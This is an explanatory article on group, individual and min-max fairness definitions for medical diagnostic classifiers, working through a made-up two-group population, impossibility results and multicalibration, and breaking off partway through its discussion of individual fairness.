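# Group, Individual, Counterfactual and Min-Max Fairness in Medical Diagnostic Classifiers

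## Diagnostic classifiers, error rates and patient subgroups

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that estimates, from a medical image or a patient's record, how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers usually report its accuracy as an average over all the patients in a test. This average can hide very different results for different kinds of patient (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*). For example, Face2Gene, a program that recognizes Down syndrome from images of faces, was 80% accurate for Caucasian patients and 36.8% accurate for African patients (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*).

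Researchers who study fairness in medical AI try to determine when a difference like this is unjust and what conditions a classifier must meet to be fair. They have not agreed on an answer, but most proposals belong to one of four families: group, individual, counterfactual and min-max fairness. The same classifier can be fair under one family and unfair under another. To understand why, the reader needs a few measures of accuracy from medical statistics and some idea of how a classifier reaches its result.

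### From image or record to flag

A classifier learns from the records of patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Logistic regression, an old and still common method, multiplies each item in a patient's record, such as age or a blood value, by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A neural network repeats this kind of weighting through many layers, which allows it to work directly on the pixels of an image. Training adjusts the weights of both so that their outputs fit the recorded diagnoses as closely as possible on average. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization, includes no fairness requirement. A group with few patients in the data adds little to the average, so the weights can fit that group badly with almost no effect on the overall fit.

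A diagnostic classifier outputs a score, which may be a probability or only a ranking. Transpara, a commercial program for breast screening, produces rankings. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, it analyses mammograms with convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images, and gives each examination a raw score from 0 to 98. It then converts the highest raw score into an exam score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each step. A 10 therefore means that the mammogram is among the most suspicious tenth, not that the woman has cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives the detection rates that the vendor expects: 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations with raw scores up to 42, 4 per 1,000 for scores of 43 to 74, and 167 per 1,000 for scores of 75 and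 above, so about five in six examinations in the top band should lead to no cancer diagnosis.

The classifier flags every patient whose score lies above a threshold. A flag leads to an action such as a biopsy, a referral or a closer look. In the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read each mammogram with an exam score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. The threshold determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, and the radiologists still made the diagnosis.

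Where to put the threshold is a medical judgement about which errors do more harm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the case of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. Write *B* for the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with a malignant tumor, and *H* for its harm to a woman with a benign one. For a woman whose probability of malignancy is *p*, advanced surgery does more good than harm on average when

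*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

The two sides are equal at the threshold *t*, so *t* / (1 − *t*) = *H* / *B*. At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 1 to 9, so a surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). A threshold of 50% gives both kinds of error the same weight, but doctors rarely consider them equally bad.

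### Measures of accuracy

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women who had surgery, 434 of them with a malignant tumor. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumor (true positives) and 164 a benign one (false positives). Of the 316 women it did not flag, 296 had a benign tumor (true negatives) and 20 a malignant one (false negatives). Four basic measures can be calculated from these counts, with "ill" meaning having a malignant tumor and "healthy" meaning having a benign one.

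| Measure | Meaning | Fraction | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all patients who are ill | ill / all patients | 434/894 = 49% |
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients whom the classifier flags | true positives / all ill | 414/434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the classifier does not flag | true negatives / all healthy | 296/460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | true positives / all flagged | 414/578 = 72% |

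Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the classifier runs. The doctor and the patient see the flag, and positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease. This probability depends heavily on prevalence. If only 100 women in 1,000 had a malignant tumor, and sensitivity and specificity stayed as they are in the table, the model would flag about 95 women with a malignant tumor and 321 with a benign one. Its positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 23%. When two groups of patients have different rates of disease, a flag can therefore be much more likely to be correct in one group than in the other, even if the classifier has identical sensitivity and specificity in both.

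Lowering the threshold can only flag additional patients, so it never reduces sensitivity or raises specificity. Calibration and AUC do not depend on the threshold because they describe the scores themselves.

A classifier is calibrated if, at each score, the predicted risk matches the share of patients who are ill. For example, about 20% of patients with a score of 20% should be ill. The test group for ADNEX had 23% more malignant tumors than the model's predicted probabilities added up to, so the model underestimated risk on average.

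AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. It is calculated as the fraction of all ill-healthy pairs in which the ill patient scores higher, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and ADNEX reached 0.91. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and Van Calster and colleagues show how much information this omits. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, even if she clearly had cancer.

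Researchers can apply the same measures to a whole clinical procedure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) does this for the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with the standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The figures for the AI arm measure the combined accuracy of the software and the radiologists, not that of the software alone. Gommers and colleagues also compared subgroups, which is where questions of fairness begin, and found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density.

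### A population with two groups

A sensitive attribute is a patient characteristic, such as race, sex or age, across which one judges fairness. A subgroup is all patients who share one value of that attribute, or one combination of values when there are several attributes (women over 70, for example). *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms that had lower sensitivity for women aged 40 to 49 than for older women. A clinician who relies on it can miss a larger share of cancers in the younger subgroup.

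Real cases like this may combine several faults, such as too few patients from one subgroup, poorer images and mistaken diagnoses in the records. The definitions are easier to compare in a made-up population with none of these faults. The one used here has two groups of 1,000 patients, all tested for the same disease.

In group A, 200 patients have a 60% risk of being ill and the other 800 have a 10% risk. In group B, 100 patients have a 55% risk and the other 900 have a 5% risk. The classifier gives each patient a score equal to their true risk, which is the best the available information allows. The threshold is 50% for every patient.

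The classifier therefore flags the 200 high-risk patients in group A, of whom 120 (60%) are ill and 80 are healthy. Of the 800 patients it does not flag, 80 (10%) are ill and 720 are healthy. In group B, it flags 100 patients, of whom 55 are ill and 45 are healthy. Of the 900 it does not flag, 45 are ill and 855 are healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill (prevalence) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
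| Flagged | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| True positives | 120 | 55 |
| False positives | 80 | 45 |
| False negatives | 80 | 45 |
| True negatives | 720 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 120/200 = 60% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Specificity | 720/800 = 90% | 855/900 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 120/200 = 60% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Correct decisions | 840/1,000 = 84% | 910/1,000 = 91% |
| Calibration | exact | exact |
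| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The AUC is 75% in both groups. In group A, a random ill patient has a 60% chance of being in the high-risk band, and a random healthy patient has a 90% chance of being in the low-risk band, so the ill patient scores higher in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs. The two tie in another 42% of pairs, and ties count half, which gives 54% + 21% = 75%. In group B, the ill patient scores higher in 52.25% of pairs and the two tie in 45.5%, which also gives 75%.

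Is this classifier unfair?

It is not obvious which group the classifier serves worse. It misses 45% of ill patients in group B and 40% in group A, and a flag is also less likely to be right in group B. But healthy patients in group A have a 10% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% in group B. In absolute numbers, the classifier also misses more ill patients in group A (80) than in group B (45).

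A defender of the classifier could reply that every score is correct and that the same rule applies to everyone, so any two patients with the same risk get the same decision, whichever group they belong to. The error rates differ only because the two groups have different mixtures of high and low risk, and perfect scores do not remove that difference. For all 2,000 patients together, sensitivity is 58% and specificity is 93%, and these combined figures do not show that the error rates differ between the groups.

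Whether the difference is an injustice depends on what fairness is supposed to make equal, if it has to make anything equal.

### Four families of definitions

Group fairness requires some statistic, such as sensitivity or positive predictive value, to be equal across subgroups. Individual fairness requires similar patients to receive similar predictions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's prediction would have been the same if the patient's sensitive attribute had been different. Min-max fairness requires the highest subgroup error to be as small as possible.

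Clinical researchers use group fairness far more often than individual or counterfactual fairness. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 studies and found group fairness in 435 (93.1%). Only 20 studies (4.3%) used individual fairness, a category in which they include counterfactual measures. Eight of the 20 compared similar patients, and seven (about 1.5% of all the studies) tested what happens when a patient's attribute changes, which is counterfactual fairness. Another 18 studies dealt with how evenly or appropriately a quantity such as model accuracy is distributed among participants such as hospitals. The review has no category for min-max fairness.

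Narrower reviews show a similar pattern. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) names all four families but lists min-max fairness for only two of the 63 imaging studies it collected. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) found group measures in all 35 studies reviewed, though its search stopped at November 2022.

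Matos and colleagues counted fairness metrics rather than studies. They found 63 in work on clinical prediction, of which 61 were group metrics and two were individual. They excluded metrics that need counterfactual predictions, so their count doesn't show how common those are. They also classify "worst-group recall", the lowest sensitivity of any subgroup, as a group metric, although its aim is close to that of min-max fairness. Some of the apparent neglect of min-max fairness may therefore come from how reviewers categorize the literature.

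Convenience probably explains much of the imbalance. As Gao and colleagues note, a researcher can compute group measures from the predictions, the diagnoses and the sensitive attribute alone. Individual fairness also needs a measure of how similar two patients are, and causal definitions such as counterfactual fairness need a causal model, but hospital data contain neither.

Even within group fairness, researchers concentrate on a few statistics. Of the 435 studies that Liu and colleagues counted, 346 compared performance measures such as accuracy or sensitivity across subgroups, and 134 compared how often the classifier gave a positive result. Only 14 considered calibration. The classifier in the made-up population is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but most of the studies would have tested it on measures that differ between them.

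## Group fairness as equal rates across patient groups

Group fairness can mean equality in many statistics, and Gao and colleagues list fourteen definitions. The five that matter most for diagnosis differ in which patients they compare.

### Five definitions

In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means the patient is ill and *Y* = 0 means the patient is healthy. *D* = 1 means the classifier flags the patient, *S* is the patient's score and *G* is the patient's group. The vertical bar stands for "among patients with", so P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1) is sensitivity.

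Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

Under this rule, the classifier flags patients in both groups at the same rate. The rule does not ensure that the flags are correct, because its formula does not include the diagnosis *Y*.

Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B).

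Equal sensitivity means that an ill patient has the same chance of detection in either group. Gao and colleagues recommend this criterion where a missed case does the most harm. Researchers have applied it to chest X-ray classifiers but disagree about what the differences they found mean.

Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds the same one for healthy patients:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = B).

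When false positive rates are equal, a healthy patient has the same risk of a false alarm in either group. Gao and colleagues cite a rapid COVID-19 screening tool for emergency departments, where missed cases and false alarms both matter. If sensitivity differs between groups, some go without proper monitoring, and if the false positive rate differs, some undergo more unnecessary tests.

Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive value:

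P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B).

Predictive parity means that when the model flags a patient, the flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If its flags are less often right for elderly patients, a larger share of those flagged will face needless interventions and worry.

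Calibration within groups requires every score to match the actual risk in each group separately:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*, for every score *s*.

A score of 20% then means a 20% risk, whichever group the patient belongs to. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version that drops the final "= *s*". A score of 20% that means a 30% risk in both groups would pass the weaker version but fail the stricter one.

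The classifier in the made-up population satisfies only one of the five:

| Definition | What must match | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | 20% | 10% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 60% | 55% | No |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | 60% and 10% | 55% and 5% | No |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 60% | 55% | No |
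| Calibration within groups | Score and actual risk | exact | exact | Yes |

Predictive parity can fail even when calibration holds, because positive predictive value is the average risk among all flagged patients, whose scores can lie anywhere above the threshold. In group A those scores are all 60%, and in group B they are all 55%. Chouldechova notes that this can happen whenever the groups have different distributions of scores.

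With real patients, calibration within groups is harder to establish. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* checks it in 487 stroke patients in northern Israel, using a model that predicts death in hospital without any information on population group. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, and 31 occurred. Among Arab patients it predicted 15.6, and 10 occurred. The model seems to underestimate risk for Jewish patients and overestimate it for Arab patients, but the numbers are small. In each group, the confidence interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths includes 1, and the evidence for a difference between the groups is borderline (*p* = 0.048).

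### Why the definitions conflict

No classifier that makes the usual mistakes can satisfy all five definitions if the disease is more common in one group than in the other. Chouldechova proved one version of this result, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved another. Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both races. Both findings were correct, and some conflict of this kind was unavoidable because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

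The proof needs only the counts from the previous section. Take a group of *N* patients with prevalence *p*. Write TPR for sensitivity (the true positive rate), FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for positive predictive value. The classifier produces

TPR × *p* × *N* true positives and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* false positives.

By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

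FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

This identity holds in any group where the classifier finds at least one ill patient. It gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60 = 10% in group A of the table and 0.111 × 0.818 × 0.55 = 5% in group B.

Suppose two groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV, and the FPR is not zero. Then *p* / (1 − *p*), and therefore the prevalence, must also be the same in both. So if prevalence differs, at least one of the three rates must differ, and a classifier cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

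If a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients, its positive predictive value in each group depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, it flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 160/240 = 66.7%. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so the value is 80/170 = 47.1%. To raise the second group's value to 66.7% at the same sensitivity, the developer would have to cut that group's false positive rate from 10% to 4.4%, which would violate equalized odds. Raising it through sensitivity alone would require a sensitivity of 180%, which is impossible.

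There are two exceptions. If prevalence is equal, the conflict disappears. If prediction is perfect, the false positive rate is 0 and the positive predictive value is 100%, so both sides of the identity are zero at any prevalence. (For this particular pair of definitions, it is enough that the classifier never flags a healthy patient, even if it misses some ill ones.)

Kleinberg and colleagues work with scores, so their result does not depend on a threshold. They combine calibration within groups with two "balance" conditions: the average score of ill patients must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of healthy patients. Let *x* be the average score of the ill and *y* that of the healthy. In a calibrated group the scores average out to the prevalence, so

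*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*).

If *p* differs between the groups but *x* and *y* do not, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The made-up population fails both balance conditions. Its ill patients have an average score of 40% in group A and 32.5% in group B, and its healthy patients average 15% and 7.5%. When prevalence is equal, a developer can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for diagnosis. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. These results hold however the scores are produced, so they also apply to a doctor's own estimates of risk.

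Prevalence can differ greatly between patient groups. According to *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 56.2% of emergency patients aged 65 and over needed a hospital bed, compared with 31.5% of younger patients. The model ranked patients about equally well in both age groups (AUC 0.81). If its sensitivity and specificity were also equal in both, the identity implies that the odds that a flagged patient needed a bed would be 2.8 times as high for the older group.

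Equalizing error rates can widen the gap in positive predictive value. In the made-up population, the classifier can achieve equalized odds by leaving a random 1 in 21 of group A's high-risk patients unflagged and flagging a random 1 in 21 of group B's low-risk patients. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 57.1% and a false positive rate of 9.5%. But the gap in positive predictive value grows from 5 points to 20 (60% in group A and 40% in group B). The classifier also finds about four fewer ill patients across both groups and raises about 37 more false alarms. The scores are still calibrated, but two patients with the same risk may now receive different decisions, which supporters of a single threshold for everyone consider unfair in itself.

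### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Since some measure must differ between groups, it matters which differences a patient could reasonably complain about. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) argue in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that unequal error rates are often harmless. They imagine a forecast, made a year ahead, that gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten winter days in one city and 20% for each of ten in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecast could hardly have been better. But it violates balance, because the dry days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so there was no way to treat them alike without making the forecast worse.

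*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a similar argument about defendants awaiting trial. The risk scores had a slightly higher AUC for black defendants than for white ones (0.76 against 0.75), but black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. As in the made-up population, a group's error rates depend on its mix of risks as well as on the quality of the scores. A developer can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate by making the predictions for that group worse.

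This shows that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a bad classifier, but they may still burden the healthy patients who get more false alarms. Kleinberg and colleagues care about balance because healthy people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. How serious the burden is depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A second look at an image does the patient little harm, whereas a biopsy can cause injury.

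The case for equal error rates is weak when the difference in prevalence is well understood. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predicted risks of Ashkenazi patients to equalize false positive rates would only misinform them.

### Demographic parity and doubtful diagnoses

Demographic parity has a defect as a standard for diagnosis, because even a perfect classifier violates it when prevalence differs between groups. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, a perfect classifier flags exactly those percentages. Gao and colleagues say health researchers seldom use demographic parity for this reason, and give the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men. Xu and colleagues add that training for demographic parity may stop a model from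 using relevant clinical characteristics and so make it worse for every group.

In the made-up population, the classifier finds fewer ill patients if it must flag 150 patients in each group. In group A it can flag only 150 of the 200 high-risk patients, so it finds 90 ill patients instead of 120. In group B it must add 50 low-risk patients to the 100 high-risk ones, and it finds 2.5 more ill patients on average. The total number of flags is still 300, but the number of ill patients found drops from 175 to 147.5.

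Chouldechova thinks demographic parity is better suited to employment or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions. Its one advantage in medicine is that it does not use the recorded diagnosis, which the other four definitions all treat as the truth, though this is also what makes it a poor standard.

Suppose doctors have overlooked another 100 ill patients among the 900 low-risk members of group B. The true prevalence in group B is then 20%, the same as in group A, but the record still shows 10%. A classifier trained on the record gives those 900 patients a score of 5%, when 16% of them are ill. Measured against the record, its scores are perfectly calibrated and its sensitivity in group B is 55%, but its true sensitivity there is 27.5%. No check that relies on the record can reveal the difference. The gap in flag rates, 20% against 10%, does at least give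 a reason to ask whether the disease is really half as common in group B or whether doctors only diagnose it half as often. Answering that takes evidence from outside the data, such as a survey that tests everyone.

Recorded outcomes can mislead on a large scale. Gao and colleagues describe a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients' care, so they were in significantly poorer health than white patients with the same score.

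Gao and colleagues also cite a study that compared flag rates across ethnic and racial groups for models of heart failure outcomes. The rates differed most in models without data on patients' social circumstances, and adding those data reduced the differences without lowering overall accuracy. Conditional statistical parity is a refinement that compares flag rates only among patients who are alike in factors such as age and existing illnesses, so that those factors cannot explain a remaining gap.

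### Harm that a group average hides

All five definitions compare averages, and an average over a large group can hide what happens to a smaller group within it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a classifier that depends on race and sex together. In a medical version, 400 patients might be ill, with 100 in each of four subgroups: black men, black women, white men and white women. The classifier flags every ill black man and white woman but misses every ill black woman and white man. Its sensitivity is therefore 50% for each sex and each race, so an audit that checked race and sex separately would find that it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

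Real classifiers show milder forms of the same problem. Kearns and colleagues found such violations after applying standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes their later experiments, in which common fairness techniques often equalized rates for each attribute but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

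It might seem that the remedy is to require equal rates in every possible subgroup. But "the patients whom this classifier gets wrong" is also a subgroup, and any imperfect classifier is unfair to it. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to subgroups that a simple rule can pick out from the sensitive attributes, such as "black and female and over 70". They call this subgroup fairness. For missed diagnoses, their condition is that every such subgroup *g* satisfies

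*α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*) ≤ *γ*,

where *α*(*g*) is the share of all patients who are ill members of *g*, *β*(*g*) is the gap between the subgroup's miss rate and the overall miss rate, and *γ* is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. In the example, ill black women make up 5% of all patients and the gap is 50 percentage points, so the product is 0.025. With a tolerance of 0.01, the classifier fails.

Weighting by size means that a classifier can pass even when it fails a very small subgroup. If a subgroup had only ten ill patients among the 2,000 and the classifier missed all ten, the product would be 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the classifier would pass. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate the miss rate of a tiny subgroup. Dropping the weights would cause other errors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard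 fairness measures frequently report violations that are essentially noise in small intersecting subgroups.

Another difficulty is that the number of subgroups at least doubles with each additional attribute. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a badly served subgroup is as hard as finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes better than chance. If such a rule exists, the patients it picks out are a subgroup that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can find such a rule in every case. Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used them to train classifiers with nearly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups, defined by 18 attributes in a crime dataset.

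Subgroup fairness still equalizes error rates or flag rates, so the objection from the rain forecast also applies to it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from calibration instead.

### How multicalibration works

A classifier can be calibrated within a group and still miss the group's high-risk patients. If a developer gave everyone in group A of the made-up population a score of 20%, the scores would be calibrated for that group, since 20% of its members are ill. But no patient would reach the 50% threshold, so the classifier would not help the 200 high-risk patients. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring calibration, within a small tolerance, in each of many specified subgroups. The subgroups may overlap, and their definitions can use any information in the record, including blood values and symptoms.

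The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows.

1. Give every patient a starting score of 50%, or begin with the scores of an existing model.
2. Divide the range of scores into narrow bands.
3. For each subgroup on the list and each band, take the patients who belong to both. Skip the combination if it contains too few patients.
4. Compare the average score of these patients with the share of them who are ill. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all their scores by the difference.
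5. Go through the list again, because a shift for one subgroup can disturb another that overlaps with it. Stop when a complete pass needs no correction.
6. Give all patients in the same band the band's average score.

Suppose that a blood marker identifies the 200 high-risk patients in group A, and that the list contains "patients in group A with the marker" and "all patients in group A". Every patient starts with a score of 20%. In the first subgroup, 60% are ill, so the algorithm raises those 200 scores by 40 points. In the second, the patients who still have a score of 20% are the 800 without the marker. Only 10% of them are ill, so the algorithm lowers their scores by 10 points. The next pass requires no corrections, because every score in group A now matches the illness rate among patients with the same marker status.

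The process must end because every correction brings the scores closer to the true risks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the distance as the sum of the patients' squared errors. In the example, the total starts at 200 × 0.4² + 800 × 0.1² = 40, falls to 8 after the first correction and reaches 0 after the second. In general, each correction reduces the total by at least a fixed amount, and the total cannot go below zero.

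The same argument explains why multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting any existing model in this way raises its average squared error at most slightly, and that large changes to its scores always improve them. The data required grows slowly with the number of subgroups, but steeply as the tolerance tightens or the smallest subgroup shrinks. In the worst case, searching a very long list of subgroups is as hard as the audit that Kearns and colleagues studied.

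Because each correction uses only the average outcome in a subgroup, the method can work without individual records. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes a model built without individual data on COVID-19 patients. The developers corrected a baseline model until its predictions matched the fatality rates reported for each age group and sex. They had planned to do the same for patients with other illnesses, but gave up because they doubted the quality of the published figures.

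### A test in two emergency departments

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested multicalibration on models that predict, soon after a patient arrives, whether they will need a hospital bed. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They compared uncorrected models, models corrected separately for race, ethnicity and gender, and models corrected for every combination of these attributes. The tolerance for calibration error was one percentage point, and the algorithm ignored any combination of subgroup and score band with less than 0.1% of the patients. They repeated the experiment 100 times, training on a random half of the visits and testing on the other half.

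The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates in the combined subgroups, such as Asian men or Hispanic women.

| Hospital | No correction | Attributes separately | Attributes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Boston Children's | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |

The AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value, as expected from the theory. At Beth Israel Deaconess, correcting for combinations of attributes doubled the improvement from correcting for each attribute separately. At Boston Children's, the separate corrections had already achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining gaps are still far above the one-point tolerance, so the correction was less precise for patients other than those it was fitted on. For American Indian or Alaska Native men, who made up about 0.1% of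 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, the average gap fell from 11.9 to 9.7 points (confidence interval 3.3 to 15.9).

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a study in which Barda and colleagues recalibrated two established risk scores, one for cardiovascular disease and one for fractures, using data on more than a million patients for each. Their subgroups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 patients in each subgroup. All the patients came from one Israeli health organization, Clalit, so it is unclear whether the corrections would hold elsewhere. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical models often perform worse when used in a different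 place or period.

Lett and colleagues rejected demographic parity for their models because admission rates differed so much between subgroups. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 39% of visits by white patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by black patients. But admission is a doctor's decision, and one cannot tell from these rates alone how much of the gap comes from age and severity of illness and how much from unequal treatment. A well-calibrated model will reproduce the gap in either case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration addresses errors that arise when an algorithm learns from data, not unfairness already in the data.

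## Individual fairness as similar predictions for similar patients

Multicalibration still compares averages, though across many small subgroups. Individual fairness compares patients two at a time and requires that patients who are alike in the relevant respects receive similar predictions. The idea goes back to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned the idea of treating similar individuals similarly into a mathematical condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They thought demographic parity gave individuals too little protection. A classifier could satisfy demographic parity by flagging the 150 sickest patients in group A and a random 150 in group B, so a very ill patient in group B could go unflagged while a healthy one got a biopsy.

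### The Lipschitz condition

For a classifier that gives scores, the condition is

|*S*(*i*) − *S*(*j*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*i*, *j*), for every pair of patients *i* and *j*.

*S*(*i*) and *S*(*j*) are the two patients' scores, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference between them. The distance *d*(*i*, *j*) measures how much the patients differ in the respects that matter for the task, with 0 meaning no difference. The constant *L* is the most the scores may differ per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this bound a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues build the scaling into *d*, so they need no *L*; the version with a separate *L* appears in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

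The condition applies to flags as well as scores. Dwork and colleagues allow a classifier to decide partly by chance, so the difference between two patients' flags is measured as the difference between their probabilities of being flagged. With an ordinary threshold, each probability is either 0 or 1.

A classifier's scores can therefore satisfy the condition even when its flags violate it. In the made-up population, the high-risk patients have a 60% risk in group A and a 55% risk in group B. If the distance between two patients is the difference in their true risks and *L* is 1, these patients are 0.05 apart and their scores also differ by 0.05, which the condition allows. If the threshold rises from 50% to 58%, the classifier flags the patient at 60% but not the one at 55%, so their flags differ by 1, twenty times the limit. An *L* of 20 would allow this, but two patients at 57.9% and 58.1%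 would need an *L* of 500.

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the individual fairness requirement by a small slack *τ*, which allows similar patients' scores to be slightly too far apart. The slack does not help when similar patients fall on opposite sides of a threshold, because their flags then differ by the largest possible amount.

Dwork and colleagues avoid the jump by giving each patient a probability of being flagged. Given the distances, their method finds the probabilities that minimize the expected loss, such as the number of wrong decisions, while satisfying the condition for every pair of patients. The made-up population has almost two million pairs, but this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With *L* = 1 and both kinds of error counted equally, the best solution for this population is to flag each high-risk patient in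 group A with a probability of 50%, each one in group B with a probability of 45%, and nobody else. This finds about 85 ill patients, compared with 175 for the ordinary 50% threshold. With a larger *L*, the condition raises the expected loss less. Once *L* reaches about 2.2, the 50% threshold itself satisfies the condition, because nobody in this population has a risk between 10% and 55%.

Few doctors would let a lottery decide who gets a biopsy, and other fields also rely on sharp cutoffs. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would also forbid a minimum driving age.

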